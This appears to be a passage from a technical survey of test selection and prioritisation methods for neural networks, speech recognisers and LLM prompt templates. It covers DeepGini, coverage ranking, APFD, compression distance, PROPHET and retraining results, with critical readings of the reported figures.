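A classifier that gives two labels nearly equal probability is more likely to be wrong than one that strongly favours a single label. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, turned this into a score for ranking tests. If the model gives test t the probabilities p₁ to p_N for its N classes, then:

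DeepGini(t) = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N²)

This is the chance that two labels drawn at random according to the model's own probabilities will differ. It is 0 when the model is certain and highest when all the classes are equally likely. In an example adapted from Feng and colleagues, a model sorts four reviews into three classes:

| Review | Negative | Neutral | Positive | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
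| A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.54 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.64 |

For D, the sum is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36, which leaves 0.64. People would check D first, then A, C and B.

The score takes almost no computation beyond running the model, because it uses only the final probabilities. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022) points out that relying on these probabilities also limits the score to classification. A speech recogniser or a chatbot produces free text, so it has no short list of classes to compare.

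Uncertainty is a moderately good guide to which inputs a model will misclassify. *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* (2019) reports a correlation of about 0.4 between uncertainty measures and misclassification on real data, and about 0.6 when the data also included adversarial inputs.

### Ranking by coverage

A tester can also rank tests by coverage, either by how much each covers alone or by how much each adds to the tests already chosen. The second method is greedy, meaning that it takes the best available test at each step without looking ahead. In this made-up case, four tests cover eight units:

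| Test | Units covered |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| C | 5, 6, 7 |
| D | 8 |

Ranking the tests by their individual coverage gives the order A, B, C, D. The greedy method also starts with A, but then picks C, which adds two units, and D, which adds one. B comes last because it adds no new units. The first three tests cover all eight units in the greedy order, but only seven in the other.

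In practice the greedy method soon has no new units left to cover. Feng and colleagues applied it to a small classifier and 10,000 images of handwritten digits. With neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75, 22 images reached the same coverage as all 10,000. With top-k coverage (k = 1), 86 images did. The method could order the thousands that remained only by each image's own coverage, which under top-k coverage is the same for every image.

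To compare the orders, Feng and colleagues used the average percentage of fault detection, or APFD. If k of n tests fail and the failures are at positions o₁ to o_k in the list, then:

APFD = 1 − (o₁ + … + o_k) / (k × n) + 1 / (2n)

Scores are rescaled so that the best possible test order gets 1 and the worst gets 0. A random order scores about 0.5. DeepGini scored 0.984 and took less than half a second. K-multisection coverage scored 0.599 and took more than nine hours, and top-k coverage scored 0.023.

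The last figure can't be a fair measure of top-k coverage, which ranked fewer than 1% of the images before running out of new units to cover. A random order of the rest would have scored about 0.5, so the program probably broke ties in an order that happened to put nearly all the failures last. This problem affects DeepGini's lead over the coverage criteria but not its score. The LeCov and RACC rankings described earlier are also of this kind, and also gave mixed results.

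### Shrinking a language test suite

Greedy selection can also remove tests instead of ordering them. Selection by Mask Neuron Coverage, which counts only the neurons for words and word pairs that matter to the target model, filters test suites from CheckList, a tool that writes many sentences from templates. If "I liked the cabin crew" and "I liked this aircraft" activate the same neurons, the filter keeps only the first.

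Sekhon and colleagues started with about 1,500 tests for each of 23 kinds of change to film-review sentiment data. The method removed about 63% of these tests on both BERT and RoBERTa. They report that the share of failing tests rose by an average of 13.78 percentage points on BERT and 7.29 on RoBERTa. But these figures use the best of ten coverage thresholds for each kind of change, chosen after seeing the results. Averaged over all ten thresholds, the share rose by 1.55 points on BERT and fell by 1.85 on RoBERTa.

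The results for tests that replace people's names show how much the choice of threshold matters. BERT's failure rate on these tests was 5.14% before filtering, averaged 16.86% after filtering, and reached 100% at the best threshold. The 100% rate probably means only a handful of tests were left.

A random subset would keep the original failure rate on average, so the filter did little better than chance at keeping failures. Suppose 150 of 1,500 tests fail. Removing 63% of the tests leaves 555, and if the failure rate rises from 10% to 11.55%, about 64 of those fail, so more than half of the failures are lost. This may not matter if the lost failures repeated the ones that remain, but the study did not count distinct faults.

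A simpler way to remove repeats from a finished pool is to compare the texts' embeddings, as Sorokin and colleagues do during a search. This needs no access to the target model's neurons.

### Choosing tests unlike those already run

Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, rank tests for prompt templates by their distance from earlier tests. A prompt template is a fixed instruction with gaps for the user's input, such as "Write a reply to this invitation" followed by the invitation. At each step, the program draws some candidates from the pool of tests, measures how far each is from its nearest neighbour among the tests already run, and runs the candidate with the greatest distance.

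The distance that worked best was normalised compression distance. If C(x) is the size of text x after a program like zip has compressed it, and xy is the two texts joined together, then:

distance(x, y) = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Two similar texts compress well together because the second repeats much of the first, so the distance between them is small. The calculation uses only the input text, so the tester can rank a whole pool before running the model.

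Yoon and colleagues tested 46 templates for tasks such as arithmetic, logic and classification on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They report that ordering tests by compression distance improved APFD by 7.24% on average and by up to 34.3% compared with random order. The task-by-task results show that the average is a relative increase, equal to about 3.6 points on a scale of 0 to 100, while the maximum is an absolute increase of 34.3 points. In a pool of 100 tests, an increase of 3.6 points means that the average failure turns up between three and four places earlier.

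Results varied widely between tasks. The largest gain was on following directions to a final position, where APFD rose from 48.3 to 82.6. Compression distance did worse than random order on 17 of the 46 tasks, and on a logic task with three objects it scored 35.6 against 49.9. Distance between sentence embeddings did well on different tasks, such as sorting encyclopedia entries by topic (66.6 against 50.1), but did very badly at counting objects (26.1 against 50.6).

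Yoon and colleagues suggest that embeddings represent symbols and lists of steps poorly. Length may also explain part of the pattern, because compression distance tends to be larger between texts of different lengths, and a longer list of directions gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Ranking the inputs by length would be an easy way to check this.

In a second version, the program measures distance only from tests that the model has passed, so a new test can be close to an earlier failure. This raised APFD on 32 of the 46 tasks, though by only 0.96% on average. STELLAR-D, the search described earlier, instead moves away from known failures to find different ones. Yoon and colleagues argue that several similar failures can help a developer see a pattern. In one task, for example, the model twice mistook a company for a building because the description mentioned places. The drawback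 of the second version is that someone has to judge each answer before the program can choose the next test.

Diverse inputs also produced more varied answers, which had 9.5% more distinct words on average than answers to randomly selected inputs. Choosing 500 inputs from 1,000 took 67 seconds, or 47 seconds when the program compared candidates only with passed tests.

### Many failures and a poor estimate of accuracy

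*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 selection methods for finding failures, estimating accuracy and retraining, using images, Android apps and film reviews. (This is not the Zhang behind CAGFuzz.) The table gives some of the results for one review classifier, a recurrent network with 85% accuracy, averaged over selections of 50, 100, 150 and 200 reviews. DSA (distance-based surprise adequacy) picks inputs whose activations are unusual compared with the training data. The clusters are groups of similar mistakes. The last two columns are in percentage points.

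| Method | Mistakes found | Clusters | Error in estimated accuracy | Gain from retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.5 | 2.75 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| DeepGini | 59.8 | 2.75 | 28.1 | 4.4 |
| Neuron coverage | 1.5 | 0 | 18.7 | 4.4 |
| K-multisection coverage | 22.3 | 2.0 | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| DSA | 116.3 | 2.0 | 73.2 | 2.7 |

DSA found nearly five times as many mistakes as random selection, but they fell into fewer clusters. DeepGini found more than twice as many as random selection in the same number of clusters. Neuron coverage found almost none and also did much worse than random selection on the other three review classifiers, so a tester who checked the highest-coverage reviews first would have thought these models were much more accurate than they are.

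The methods that find the most failures give the worst estimates of accuracy, because they pick inputs on which the model does unusually badly. Across the 22 classification set-ups, DeepGini's estimate was wrong by about 36 points on average and DSA's by 73, while random selection was wrong by 2. The likely error of a random sample is also easy to work out beforehand. For a model with accuracy p and n labelled inputs, the standard error is:

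√(p × (1 − p) / n)

With an accuracy of 90%, this is 3 points for 100 labels and 1.5 points for 400.

None of the four methods designed to estimate accuracy beat random selection on average in classification. One of them, DeepEST, was off by 22.7 points. A method that picks likely failures can still estimate accuracy well if it gives them less weight in the calculation. Zhang and colleagues describe a plain accuracy calculation on the selected inputs and mention no such weighting, so DeepEST may have been at a disadvantage.

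### Confident mistakes

DeepGini ranks a mistake near the bottom if the model is confident about it. For example, if a model gives a negative review a 97% probability of being positive and gives the other two classes 2% and 1%, the score is only 0.06. Ambiguous inputs that the model gets right can also fill many of the top places.

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the robustness of test selection methods for deep neural networks*, tested 11 selection methods on image data with these two problems. The share of available failures that the failure-finding methods detected fell by up to 86.85%. This worst case came from data chosen to expose the weakness, and an ordinary pool should contain fewer such inputs. Still, confident mistakes are often the ones a developer most needs to know about, because the application has no warning of the error. Checking a small random sample alongside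 the ranked list gives the tester some chance of finding them.

Hu and colleagues also examined methods that estimate accuracy from a network's internal activations. Some of these did worse than random selection when they used an unsuitable layer.

### Choosing sentences before anyone records them

Measuring uncertainty or neuron coverage requires running the model on recordings, so neither can help choose which sentences to record. *Prioritizing Speech Test Cases* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a company that wants to extend its speech recogniser to a country with a different accent. The company has plenty of text but can pay local speakers to record only some of it. The paper's tool, PROPHET, predicts from the text alone which sentences the recogniser will get wrong.

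1. The tester runs the recogniser on a small set of existing recordings and marks each word of the correct transcripts as right or wrong. A word counts as wrong if the recogniser replaced it or left it out. Inserted words don't count, because they have no place in the correct transcript.
2. PROPHET trains the language model BERT to predict these marks from the sentence. BERT splits rare words into pieces, so each piece gets its own prediction.
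3. It scores each new sentence by the average predicted chance of an error over its n pieces:

error score = (1/n) × Σ P(piece i is wrong)

4. It ranks the sentences by this score, and the tester records or runs the highest ones first.

The average is a sensible choice because longer audio costs more to record, so a short sentence with two difficult names costs less than a long one with the same names. CrossASR's predictor, by contrast, estimates only whether a sentence will fail, so it does not distinguish a transcript with one wrong word from one with ten.

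Yang and colleagues tested three recognisers (QuartzNet, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0) on 12 datasets of accented English with about 1,130 recordings each. They trained the predictors on about 90 recordings from each dataset. They compared PROPHET with random selection, CrossASR's predictor and three phoneme-based methods, and each method could select the same total length of audio. PROPHET's selections had the highest word error rate in 35 of the 36 combinations of recogniser and dataset. On average, they contained 12.63% more word errors than those of CrossASR's predictor, which came second.

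The selected recordings had much less of an advantage as training data. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) each recogniser on each selection and tested it on recordings excluded from selection. PROPHET's selections gave the largest improvement in 11 of the 36 combinations, more than any other method's. In statistical tests, PROPHET was significantly better than every other method except CrossASR's predictor. But the 36 published results average to a relative fall in word error rate of about 21.5% with PROPHET and 21.1% with random selection, and random selection did slightly better on one of the three recognisers. Nearly all of the gain came from training on accented speech, regardless of which sentences the speakers read.

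Choosing sentences with a wide variety of speech sounds did not help either. Adding a preference for varied sounds to one of the phoneme methods, which predicts errors, made it worse at finding them. Selections with more word errors tended to produce larger improvements, but the link was positive in only 99 of 144 comparisons and statistically significant in 27 of those.

### Retraining on the failures

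CrossASR++ produces a growing store of synthetic recordings with known transcripts. *Can Differential Testing Improve Automatic Speech Recognition Systems?* presents ASREvolve, in which Asyrofi, Yang and colleagues used this store to improve the recogniser under test. They ran CrossASR++ on DeepSpeech in five one-hour rounds, with sentences from European Parliament proceedings and one synthetic voice. They set aside the failures from the first round as a test set. After each later round, they fine-tuned DeepSpeech on all the valid cases found so far outside this test set, including those it had transcribed correctly.

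Fine-tuning DeepSpeech lowered its word error rate on the test set from 7.99% to 4.33%, a relative drop of 45.81%. The number of failures CrossASR++ found fell by 25.81%, from 399 to 296. The fine-tuned DeepSpeech was also a better reference when CrossASR++ tested four other recognisers, and the number of failures found in those four rose by between 1.52% and 7.25%.

The 45.81% is an improvement on recordings that DeepSpeech had not trained on, but they shared a voice and a source with the training data. The model may have learned the quirks of one synthetic voice and the vocabulary of parliamentary debate. The experiment included no human speech. We also can't tell whether the failures were more useful for training than the successes, because DeepSpeech trained on both together.

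The test set is also biased because it contained only sentences that the original model had got wrong. Suppose a recogniser fails on 100 of 1,000 sentences, and retraining changes which ones it fails on without making it more accurate. If 40 of the old failures remain, its failure rate on the old failures drops from 100% to 40%, even though it now also fails on 60 sentences that it used to get right. This effect could explain some of the drop in DeepSpeech's word error rate. The fall from 399 failures to 296 has a similar weakness, because from the second round on, CrossASR++ prioritised sentences that it predicted would fail, and it based its first predictions on the original model's mistakes.

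A retrained model therefore needs a new test on randomly chosen inputs of the kind it will receive in use, in addition to any held-out failures. This test can also reveal new mistakes on ordinary inputs, like those that retraining caused in one of Vekariya and colleagues' image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues tested every retrained classifier on inputs it had not trained on, and found that the selections that exposed the most mistakes were the worst training data. Retraining on DSA's selections lowered accuracy by 0.28 points on average, while k-multisection coverage gave the largest gain, 4.37 points. In a smaller trial, Sekhon and colleagues added sentences chosen by Mask Neuron Coverage to BERT's training data. Its accuracy was 90.41% on film reviews and 91.03% on pairs of questions, compared with 90.45% and 90.96% when they added the same number of randomly chosen sentences.

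Fresh tests also have to exclude near-copies of the training data, which are the likely flaw in RNN-Test's retraining result. Feng and colleagues retrained on half of their adversarial images and checked the result on the other half. Four attacks had each altered most of the same original images. If the split was random, about seven in eight of the originals altered by all four attacks would have had at least one version in each half. Splitting the seeds first and keeping every mutation of a seed on the same side avoids this overlap.
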